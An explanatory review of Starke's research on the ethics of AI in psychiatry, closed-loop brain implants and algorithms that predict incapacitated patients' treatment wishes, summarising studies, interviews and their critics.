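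Medicine aims to make sick people better, so the authors want to judge a diagnostic program by its effect on patients. They imagine two versions, one that ignores ethnicity and one that uses it. If the version that uses ethnicity leads to better treatment results for both Black and white patients, using ethnicity is justified. If the version that ignores it does better for both, the distinction is a harmful bias. They expect ethnicity to help with diagnosing lupus and to do harm with schizophrenia. They still want a trial, because a program could also use ethnicity to correct for the overdiagnosis of Black patients.

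By this standard, a program can fail even if it reproduces a hospital's diagnoses perfectly. If doctors have mistaken depression for schizophrenia in Black patients, a program that copies them will lead to the wrong treatment.

The comparison does not settle what to do when one group gains and another loses. In such cases, the authors consider the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. Regulators could, for instance, refuse to approve a program that works less well for ethnic minorities.

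Who decides what counts as useful is a harder question. The authors do not want doctors to decide alone, and they suggest questionnaires in which patients report on their own health. For lupus, researchers can combine these with measurements such as protein in the urine. For schizophrenia, researchers have used hospital stays, symptom scores, personal well-being and the number of patients who stop taking their medication. These measures can conflict, since a drug may keep a patient out of hospital but leave her feeling worse. The authors ask each study to state its measure openly so that patients and doctors can make an informed choice. They do not say who should settle a disagreement, so part of the dispute over diagnosis becomes a dispute over which outcome to measure.

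Outcomes can be biased as well. *Out of their minds?* (Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca, 2023) describes a program that correctly predicted outcomes for American patients with heart failure, although a racially biased health system had influenced those outcomes. Similarly, a good diagnostic program could seem to fail Black patients who receive worse care after the diagnosis. Comparing two programs within the same group reduces this problem, but comparing one program's results across groups does not.

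The practical proposal also depends less on James than the paper suggests, since a regulator could require separate outcome tests for each group without holding any theory of truth.

### Explaining and understanding a network

Even when a program performs well, a doctor may not know why it gave a particular answer. In *Karl Jaspers and artificial neural nets*, Starke and Poppe (2022) approach this problem through the work of the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who in 1913 distinguished explaining a patient's mental life from understanding it. Explaining means finding a general causal rule by observing many cases from outside, as natural scientists do. Understanding means putting oneself in the patient's position and seeing how one mental event arises from another.

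Explaining a neural network means looking for general rules behind its output, for example with methods that show how much each factor contributed. Starke and Poppe accept that such methods rarely reveal causes in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Understanding a network means looking at its history and comparing its training with human learning. For example, one can see without following the network's weights that a program trained only on photographs of skin cancer on white skin may do very badly with Black patients, as would a dermatologist with the same training.

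Their main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. A meta-analysis found that its recommendations for stomach cancer matched those of Asian medical teams in as few as 29.9% of cases. The low agreement makes sense to someone who knows that IBM had relied on American oncologists to train the program and that treatment guidelines in China and the United States differ.

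A plausible account may still be false. Jaspers observed that gloomy autumn weather seems an understandable cause of suicide, although more people kill themselves in spring. Watson's poor match might likewise be due to differences in common mutations, as researchers have reported for lung cancer. Starke and Poppe therefore treat understanding as a source of hypotheses and a way for people without technical training to partly grasp a program.

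Their approach is open to the charge of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that lack them. Starke and Poppe concede that nobody can take a network's own point of view and that current models seem to lack consciousness. They argue on pragmatic grounds that people may compare a program with a human being where this helps them predict its behaviour. They cite an experiment by Bos and colleagues in which participants drew on their own perception to guess whether a program would label an image correctly. Some participants kept the program's abilities separate from their own. Starke and Poppe also note that critics who call algorithms stupid also describe them in human terms. They want more experiments on when such comparisons work.

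The defence is reasonable but hardly necessary for the medical examples, because someone who makes sense of Watson's recommendations is mostly making sense of American oncologists. This avoids the charge of anthropomorphism, but it is also quite different from Jaspers's aim of grasping another person's experience.

Starke and Poppe suggest explanations for technical experts and understanding for doctors and patients. Starke also worked on the needs of doctors and patients in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022), written with Laura Arbelaez Ossa and four others. He cites that paper to support designing explanations around their users and giving people information they can follow and assess.

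### Interviews with experts

Starke also interviewed 15 experts from Germany and Switzerland who develop machine learning programs for psychiatry. The interviews took place by phone or video between April 2020 and July 2021 and lasted 25 to 66 minutes each. He found candidates on the websites of psychiatric university hospitals and invited 26, all with doctorates. The published papers account for only eight of the 11 who did not take part. The participants were 13 men and two women, and ten were licensed doctors. Starke already knew three of the participants.

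The team used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers code each passage of a transcript by its meaning and group the codes into themes. Three researchers coded four interviews together, and Starke coded the rest. They found no new codes after the eleventh interview.

The experts were divided on explainability, the extent to which people can be given reasons for a model's output. One feared that without it patients would become objects, unable to follow where recommendations came from. Others pointed out that psychiatrists already prescribe drugs whose workings they do not understand. One saw a choice between an opaque program with 90% accuracy and an explainable one with 70%, although Starke and colleagues note that researchers increasingly doubt this trade-off.

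The title of their paper comes from an expert who complained that developers use explainability "as a fig leaf" to cover poor data. Developers can easily display some of a network's weights, but collecting data from the right populations and testing the program on them is difficult and expensive. The expert said researchers want to publish, not to hear that they should go to Malaysia and collect data from 500 more people. The expert also thought that users need to know about the training data and that the weights are irrelevant to them.

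Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. In a study cited by Starke and colleagues, 800 people judged a simulated AI that refused a woman a loan because of her sex. They had more trust in "explainable" versions that did not make the unfairness stand out. Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca cite a study in which American psychiatrists chose drugs less accurately after receiving a wrong recommendation with a persuasive explanation. One of Starke's experts wanted programs that doctors and patients could talk with. Chatbots have since made this easy, but their fluent answers can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

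All the experts also worried about unfairness from unrepresentative data, wanted doctors to make the final decisions and thought that medical students should learn some computer science. Only one knew the European guidelines for trustworthy AI.

In *Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology*, Starke, Elger and De Clercq (2023) used the same interviews to ask whether machine learning could improve the classification of mental disorders (nosology). All the experts wanted a better system. A few hoped that programs would discover new groups of patients in large datasets, but most were sceptical. They noted that decades of research had not found a brain change that reliably identifies any one disorder, and that existing data reflect the old categories.

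R's case illustrates the problem with the data. The program sorts only patients whom psychiatrists have already diagnosed with schizophrenia. It can divide this group into subtypes, but it cannot show that some of these patients have more in common with patients who received another diagnosis.

Other experts questioned how much a new classification would matter. One thought that a person who laughs, sleeps well and says he is not depressed is not depressed, whatever a biological marker indicates. Another feared that psychiatry would lose a rich tradition of thought if it discarded its old concepts.

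Several clinicians also mentioned, without being asked, that patients' delusions increasingly involve computers. Starke and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which a classification changes the people it describes. If AI diagnosis alters patients' symptoms, developers will have to keep updating their programs. Starke and colleagues conclude that machine learning can help researchers model complex disorders but will not reveal a fixed, natural set of them. They favour theories that combine biological and social causes, such as Denny Borsboom's account of disorders as networks of symptoms that cause one another. Deep learning usually finds only correlations, so it cannot supply the causal links such a theory needs.

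Later work gives little reason to revise this. *Understanding as a bottleneck for the data-driven approach to psychiatric science* (2023) calls talk of a data-driven revolution in psychiatry premature, and *AI and mental health* (2025) states that most models still rely on DSM categories.

Fifteen experts from one research field in two countries cannot represent psychiatry as a whole, and Starke interviewed no patients for the study. The participants may also have been more critical of machine learning than usual because they were talking to an ethicist.

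### Forensic psychiatry

Mistakes are especially serious in forensic psychiatry, where an assessment can affect whether someone goes free. In August 2023, Starke, D'Imperio and Ienca knew of no AI tool in routine use there, but they understood why researchers wanted one, given the limits of existing tools. The revised version of a widely used checklist for psychopathy was based entirely on data from male prisoners in North America. A review of the most common tools for predicting violence and other crime covered 68 studies and almost 25,000 people. Typically, 91% of the people rated low-risk did not offend, but only 41% of those rated high-risk did.

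Some researchers hope that brain data will make predictions more objective. Starke and his co-authors object, citing externalism, the view that processes in the brain and body cannot fully explain a person's mental life. Schizophrenia, for example, is partly heritable, but migration, city life and childhood adversity also affect the risk. Poverty even affects the brain's structure and function. A program that uses only brain scans may therefore pick up the effects of poverty and present them as a psychiatric fact about the defendant.

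The paper recommends that developers include information about family, work, income, housing and life events. It favors models that can register change, including in factors that make a person less likely to reoffend. It also recommends that programs assist psychiatrists without replacing them, that defendants be able to contest the results, and that doctors and lawyers receive training.

These recommendations do not require the full philosophical thesis, only that social conditions help cause mental disorders. Starke and his co-authors argue that a model without social data misses important causes, but adding the data could also do harm, because a court that receives a higher risk score for a poor defendant may detain him longer for being poor. Starke's earlier test of usefulness offers limited help, because forensic psychiatrists serve both the public and the person they assess, whose interests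 can conflict.

Parmigiani, Meynen and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in forensic mental health*, list predicting aggression and reoffending among the uses researchers have tried. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* argues that an expert's core duties, such as separating verified from unverified information, are unusually hard to automate.

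## Brain devices and the prediction of patients' wishes

Since his time at EPFL, Starke has studied, mostly with Ienca, some newer brain implants that act immediately on their own calculations. A judge or psychiatrist can disregard a program's risk score, but these implants leave no time to overrule them. With Jox, he has also worked on programs that would advise relatives and doctors when a patient can no longer express their wishes.

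### How a closed-loop device works

Conventional deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, sends current through implanted electrodes at settings that a specialist programs. Closed-loop neurotechnology also records the brain's electrical activity and adjusts its own stimulation in response. An algorithm searches the recorded signals for a pattern that accompanies the symptoms, and the stimulator changes the current. The device then measures again, so the effect of one adjustment influences the next.

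*Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known uses of closed-loop brain stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, an adaptive stimulator tracks beta rhythms in a small structure deep in the brain and adjusts the current as they change. In epilepsy, a device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration detects abnormal activity and stimulates the brain to prevent a seizure. Researchers are also testing closed-loop stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

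Suppose such a device misreads a signal and stimulates too strongly while the patient is driving. Her neurologist prescribed the device, a company built it and engineers designed the algorithm, but none of them chose that pulse. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026) names all three as possibly responsible but does not settle who is. The patient agreed to the implant, but its behaviour may have changed since. *From trade-offs to translation* (2026) therefore considers one-time consent before the operation insufficient for devices that keep adapting.

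Patients can also become unsure which actions and feelings are their own. Someone whose mood improves after a clinic visit can connect the change with the device's new settings, but a closed-loop device adjusts itself without notice, perhaps many times a day. According to Haag and colleagues, researchers have hardly explored whether patients experience these adjustments as part of their own agency or as outside influence.

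### The HYBRIDMINDS project

Starke and Ienca worked on these questions in HYBRIDMINDS, a project financed by the European neuroscience funding network ERA-NET NEURON. Their partners included Surjo Soekadar, who develops neurotechnology at the Charité hospital in Berlin, and two legal scholars, Christoph Bublitz in Hamburg and Jennifer Chandler in Ottawa. In the project, "hybrid mind" means a biological mind merged with an artificial one.

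The group held a conference in Berlin in autumn 2023 and published a summary, *HYBRIDMINDS*, a year later. Chandler distinguished six kinds of human interest that a brain device can affect, from physical survival to control over information. Bublitz suggested that the law might recognise a right to mental self-determination. The philosopher Michael Pauen saw no problem in replacing brain tissue with an implant that performs the same mental function, but he doubted that anyone knows enough about individual brains to build one.

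Participants broadly agreed that developers should concentrate on medical uses. They wanted a ban on implanting healthy people with devices that both read and stimulate the brain until these are shown to be safe and to do no long-term harm to well-being or mental freedom. They also called for long-term studies of users and strict protection of brain data. One of their worries was "oblomovization", a slide into passivity named after the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel *Oblomov*.

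Several company heads complained about European rules for medical devices. Martin Schüttler of CorTec, a Freiburg firm, said the company had gone to the United States for early studies of its brain implant because of these rules. The agreed points therefore include support for smaller companies. The summary mentions no patients among those present, though it does mention scientists, lawyers, philosophers, industry, policymakers and the media.

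Some of the same people contributed to Ienca and Starke's book *Brains and Machines*. Its opening chapter, by Soekadar, Starke and four colleagues, is about AI for brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. In *Playing Brains*, Starke and his co-authors discussed DishBrain, a system of nerve cells that researchers had trained to play the video game Pong, and urged caution in case such systems could one day suffer.

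DLD also links Starke to a session on implanted brain-computer interfaces at its Munich event in June 2026. Michael Mehringer, the first person with tetraplegia in Europe to receive a microelectrode interface, appeared there with Simon Jacob of TUM.

### What users and clinical studies report

The HYBRIDMINDS partners also wanted to know what living with a device is like. For *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024), they searched five databases in January 2022 and selected 36 studies that used interviews or similar methods. Of these, 26 dealt with deep brain stimulation and 19 with Parkinson's disease. All 36 came from Western countries.

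Users' experiences were mostly positive. In 23 of the studies, users reported that their symptoms had improved, and many felt freer and more independent. Others disliked depending on technicians and doctors, although some preferred to leave control of the device to professionals. Some patients thought they had received too little information before surgery.

Users differed in how they related to the device. One said that stimulation "becomes a part of who you are rather than changing you", while another wanted to pull the implant out. One patient came to prefer Johnny Cash to the Rolling Stones and attributed the change to the treatment. Another developed mania and depression and attempted suicide. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder fell into a crisis when they got better, because the illness had filled so much of their day.

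The same change, such as greater assertiveness, may be a side effect in Parkinson's disease but a sign of success in obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was also often unclear whether a change came from the stimulation or from the progress of the disease, and interviews alone cannot separate the two.

Starke and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on usability and neglected agency, identity and subjective experience. Their own counts only partly support this, since 31 of the 36 studies reported on subjective experience and 17 on usability. They are more convincing about two other gaps. No study followed users for longer than a year, and very few dealt with closed-loop devices that use AI. Most of what is known about patients' sense of self therefore comes from older devices that stimulate continuously.

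Haag and colleagues examined how clinical researchers write about closed-loop devices. They reviewed 66 studies, mostly of epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and tremor. Only one contained a dedicated assessment of ethical questions. The others typically mentioned no more than approval by an ethics board or the patients' written consent.

Physical harm received the most attention, with 56 studies addressing adverse effects. Four reported suicide-related events. In one, 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and most of them had a history of depression. Another study found no significant difference between patients given stimulation and those given a sham treatment, so it is unclear whether the devices caused these events. Haag and colleagues still recommend closer monitoring.

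Other subjects were largely missing. Fifteen studies measured quality of life after treatment, five examined how patients reached their decision, and none investigated effects on identity. Seven discussed costs, but none covered who would have access to the devices. One patient decided not to switch on his stimulator, to avoid repeated operations to replace the battery. In a trial that measured only tremor, this would count as a treatment failure, although the patient's choice was reasonable.

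The result calls for some caution because medical journals leave little room for ethical discussion, and a research team may have thought carefully about matters it did not publish. The 66 papers also overlap in the patients they cover. Three of them list 256 people with epilepsy, with the same average age and the same numbers of men and women, so they presumably describe the same participants.

### What clinicians want to have explained

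*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 clinicians who work with closed-loop devices. Laura Schopp, a doctoral researcher at TUM with a degree in data science, conducted the interviews between August 2024 and January 2025. Sixteen participants worked in Germany and four in Switzerland. Thirteen were neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists. The team contacted 26 women, but only two took part.

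Nine of the clinicians saw little use in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of network layers or parameters. Six were willing to use a model they could not understand, just as they already used ordinary deep brain stimulation, which helps patients although nobody fully knows how. One thought that engineers, but not doctors, needed to check how a system had reached its result.

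Participants wanted to know about the data used to train a model. Parkinson's disease takes many forms, so a doctor needs to know whether the training data came from patients like her own. Nine participants favoured charts or simple statistics that would show this. Three wanted the raw data, and four wanted developers to add information from wearable sensors, videos or patients' own reports. In Starke's earlier interviews, psychiatric experts had similarly preferred good training data to a display of a network's weights.

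Eleven participants were most concerned about how the system would affect the patient. Seven asked for clear safety limits so that a device could not, for example, deliver dangerous stimulation to someone who was driving. Clinicians also trusted recommendations that agreed with their own reasoning or "gut feeling". This is a weak basis for trust, because a program that only confirms what a doctor already believes cannot correct her mistakes.

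Only three participants asked, without being prompted, for formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the most influential factors or "what-if" examples that show how a different input would change the result. But one clinician's story suggests that such methods are more useful than most of the group thought. The clinician had worked on an algorithm that relied partly on a hormone level. The data scientist was pleased with this, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense", because the hormone merely indicated that very sick patients were taking a certain drug. Nobody could have noticed the problem without knowing that the algorithm used the hormone.

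Brain implants make such checks harder. A doctor understands what high blood pressure means and can judge whether it should affect a prediction. She usually cannot do this with a wave pattern from an electrode. Schopp and colleagues call this "dual-layer opacity", because both the input and the calculation are hard to interpret. They recommend explanations that translate brain signals into symptoms and that differ for doctors, regulators and patients. They did not interview patients, who may want more information about their implants than doctors want.

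*Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI* (Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any explanation method. The paper proposes a dashboard that shows a neurologist the recorded signals, the suggested settings, the expected benefit and the supporting evidence. Starke was not involved in that paper, but he co-wrote a survey of the field, *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026).

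### Trust beyond the clinic

In their June 2025 opinion piece *AI, neurotechnology and society*, Starke and Ienca argue that good engineering alone will not earn trust in brain devices. They see trust as a structural and social matter as well as a technical and clinical one, according to the Technical University of Munich. They say developers should involve the people affected, institutions should communicate openly and answer for their actions, and AI ethicists should work with neuroethicists. They want trust to complement regulation and warn against using it as a substitute.

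The philosopher Fred Gilbert presented a case at the Berlin conference that helps show why they look beyond the device. A patient had to give up an implant against their will and experienced its removal as a psychological trauma. An accurate algorithm would not have prevented this, because patients who come to depend on an implant also depend on the people and institutions that allow them to keep it.

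Starke and Ienca accept that neurologists cannot solve these problems alone, but ask them to put patients' interests first and to prevent failures that could damage public trust for a long time. Starke's three-part model of trust does not settle who should guarantee care for an implant over decades. That kind of problem is identified in the 2025 argument, but without a detailed solution.

### When relatives have to guess

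Starke's second line of research starts with patients who cannot make decisions, for example because of dementia or a cardiac arrest. If a patient has left written instructions, doctors can follow them. Otherwise, relatives or legal representatives have to work out what she would have wanted. In an emergency there may be no time for that, so doctors must act in her best interests, as TUM's Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine explains in *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025).

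Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. Starke and Jox cite research with imaginary cases in which fewer than 70% of relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes their predictions as no more reliable than chance. That understates their accuracy if the question has two possible answers and relatives are right well over half the time. Deciding for the patient can also cause relatives lasting distress.

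In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a patient preference predictor in such cases. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment wishes. A statistical model would then find people similar to the patient and infer her likely choice. Critics object that a decision about someone's life should reflect her own values, not those of people who share her age or religion.

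Brian Earp and colleagues tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a large language model further on texts by or about the patient to create a kind of "digital psychological twin". They argued that such a model might predict her wishes more accurately than relatives do, and that using it would respect her as an individual more than relying on population statistics. They acknowledged that the idea was still theoretical and called for prototypes that researchers could compare with human surrogates.

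### The objection to a digital twin

Starke and Jox replied in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They first doubted that the technology would work, because language models sometimes contradicted themselves or changed their moral judgements when someone rephrased a question. A relative whose view on life support changed with the wording would soon lose the right to decide. A model might also fall back on the majority view in its original training data while still using the patient's favourite phrases, and her family could then mistake that view for hers.

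These doubts were about the language models of early 2024. Models have since become much better at reasoning, which weakens the argument about consistency. The danger of false familiarity remains, because a more fluent imitation is more persuasive.

Their deeper objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. A coin toss can match the decision a patient would have made, but nobody would say it respected her. For Starke and Jox, respecting autonomy means understanding the reasons behind someone's wishes, usually through a shared history. They add that only another autonomous person, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect someone's autonomy.

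Starke and Jox think it would fail to let relatives decide with the program as an aid. Once people believed that the program was more accurate than relatives, relatives could hardly go against it, and its prediction would in effect settle the matter. Some would be glad to hand over the burden. But an end-of-life decision, unlike a diagnosis, usually can't be checked afterward, so they insist that a human being must take responsibility for it.

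The coin-toss point is persuasive against leaving the decision to a machine, but less so against using a prediction as evidence, since a daughter who consults one may still think about her father's reasons. Starke and Jox give no data on whether she would feel free to disagree with it. They recommend advance care planning instead, in which patients discuss their wishes with relatives and professionals while they still can. They nevertheless wanted someone to test a predictor, because nobody had yet done so.

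### A predictor built on Swiss data

Starke, Jox and their colleagues published such a test in *NEJM AI* in September 2025. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a representative survey of people over 50. The program had to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. According to a Technical University of Munich summary, the team compared several machine learning methods and trained three models for different situations.

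The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* covered the paper in more detail, and the table draws on both accounts.

| Model or person | Information used | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Age, sex, marital status, children, place of residence | Above 60% |
| Clinical model | The same, plus data likely to be in health records, such as illnesses, smoking and vaccinations | Higher than partners |
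| Personalized model | The same, plus values and personality, such as fear of being a burden, prayer and loneliness | Up to 70.6% |
| Partners | Their knowledge of the person | 58% |

The researchers measured accuracy with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been used for testing. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. About 800 participants had partners who also gave an answer, and all three models were more accurate than the partners.

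The models' lead over relatives in general is much less certain. The best model is only about as accurate as surrogates in earlier research, and it is wrong for about three people in ten. Many partners in the Swiss study said they did not know. If such answers count as errors, part of the gap comes from partners admitting uncertainty, which may be more useful to a doctor than a confident wrong answer.

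An accuracy figure also depends on how people's answers are divided. If 60% of a group wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 60% of the time without using any information about individual patients. The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences for the patient, since one may lead to her death against her wishes and the other to treatment she would have refused.

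The study covers one decision in one country, and its participants were imagining a cardiac arrest. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, which limits how well relatives or programs can predict them. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), by another group, tested GPT-4 on a different task. The model predicted patients' choices with about 70% accuracy after seeing some of their earlier answers. This suggests that a model can learn something from a person's own choices, but it does not show that a digital twin would work in clinical practice.

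### Does the tool fit the objection?

Building the predictor was consistent with Starke and Jox's earlier request for a proof of principle. It also differs from the digital twin they criticized, because it estimates an answer from survey data and does not imitate the patient's voice. It is therefore less likely to make relatives feel that the patient is speaking to them.

Their argument about persons is harder to reconcile with the new study. If only an autonomous person can fully respect a patient's autonomy, greater accuracy cannot give a program that ability. Yet Starke and his colleagues present their predictor as a major contribution to efforts to "fully respect patient autonomy". The two positions are compatible if the program informs a relative who then decides. But in 2024, Starke and Jox argued that relatives would be unable to resist a program with proven superior accuracy, and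 their own study is a first piece of evidence for such superiority. Still, the program is wrong about 30% of the time, so a relative who knows the patient well has good reason to overrule it.

The older complaint about population statistics applies here too. Code & Cure reports that demographic facts, such as age and sex, predicted the answers better than medical history or personal values did. Predictions are therefore especially likely to be wrong for a patient who thinks differently from most people in her demographic group, and she is also the patient who most needs someone to speak for her.

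Supporters can reply that relatives make mistakes too, and that refusing a better method leaves patients worse off. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) continued to argue for personalized predictors in *Let's Build It and Find Out!*, with Rid and Wendler among the co-authors. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the personalized version and proposes a different AI tool. The hosts of Code & Cure concluded from the partners' poor results that couples should talk about resuscitation before they need to. This is close to the advance care planning that Starke and Jox recommended in 2024.

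FRIAS describes the plan for Starke's Freiburg fellowship as building a predictor from Swiss data and then assessing its ethics, including the risk of "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating a human problem as a technical one. The work reported in the *NEJM AI* paper had completed the first part before the fellowship began. The ethical assessment would have to address the objection Starke and Jox raised in 2024. The 2026 survey of explainability by Schopp and colleagues also lists the Freiburg institute as an affiliation, but it deals with neurotechnology.
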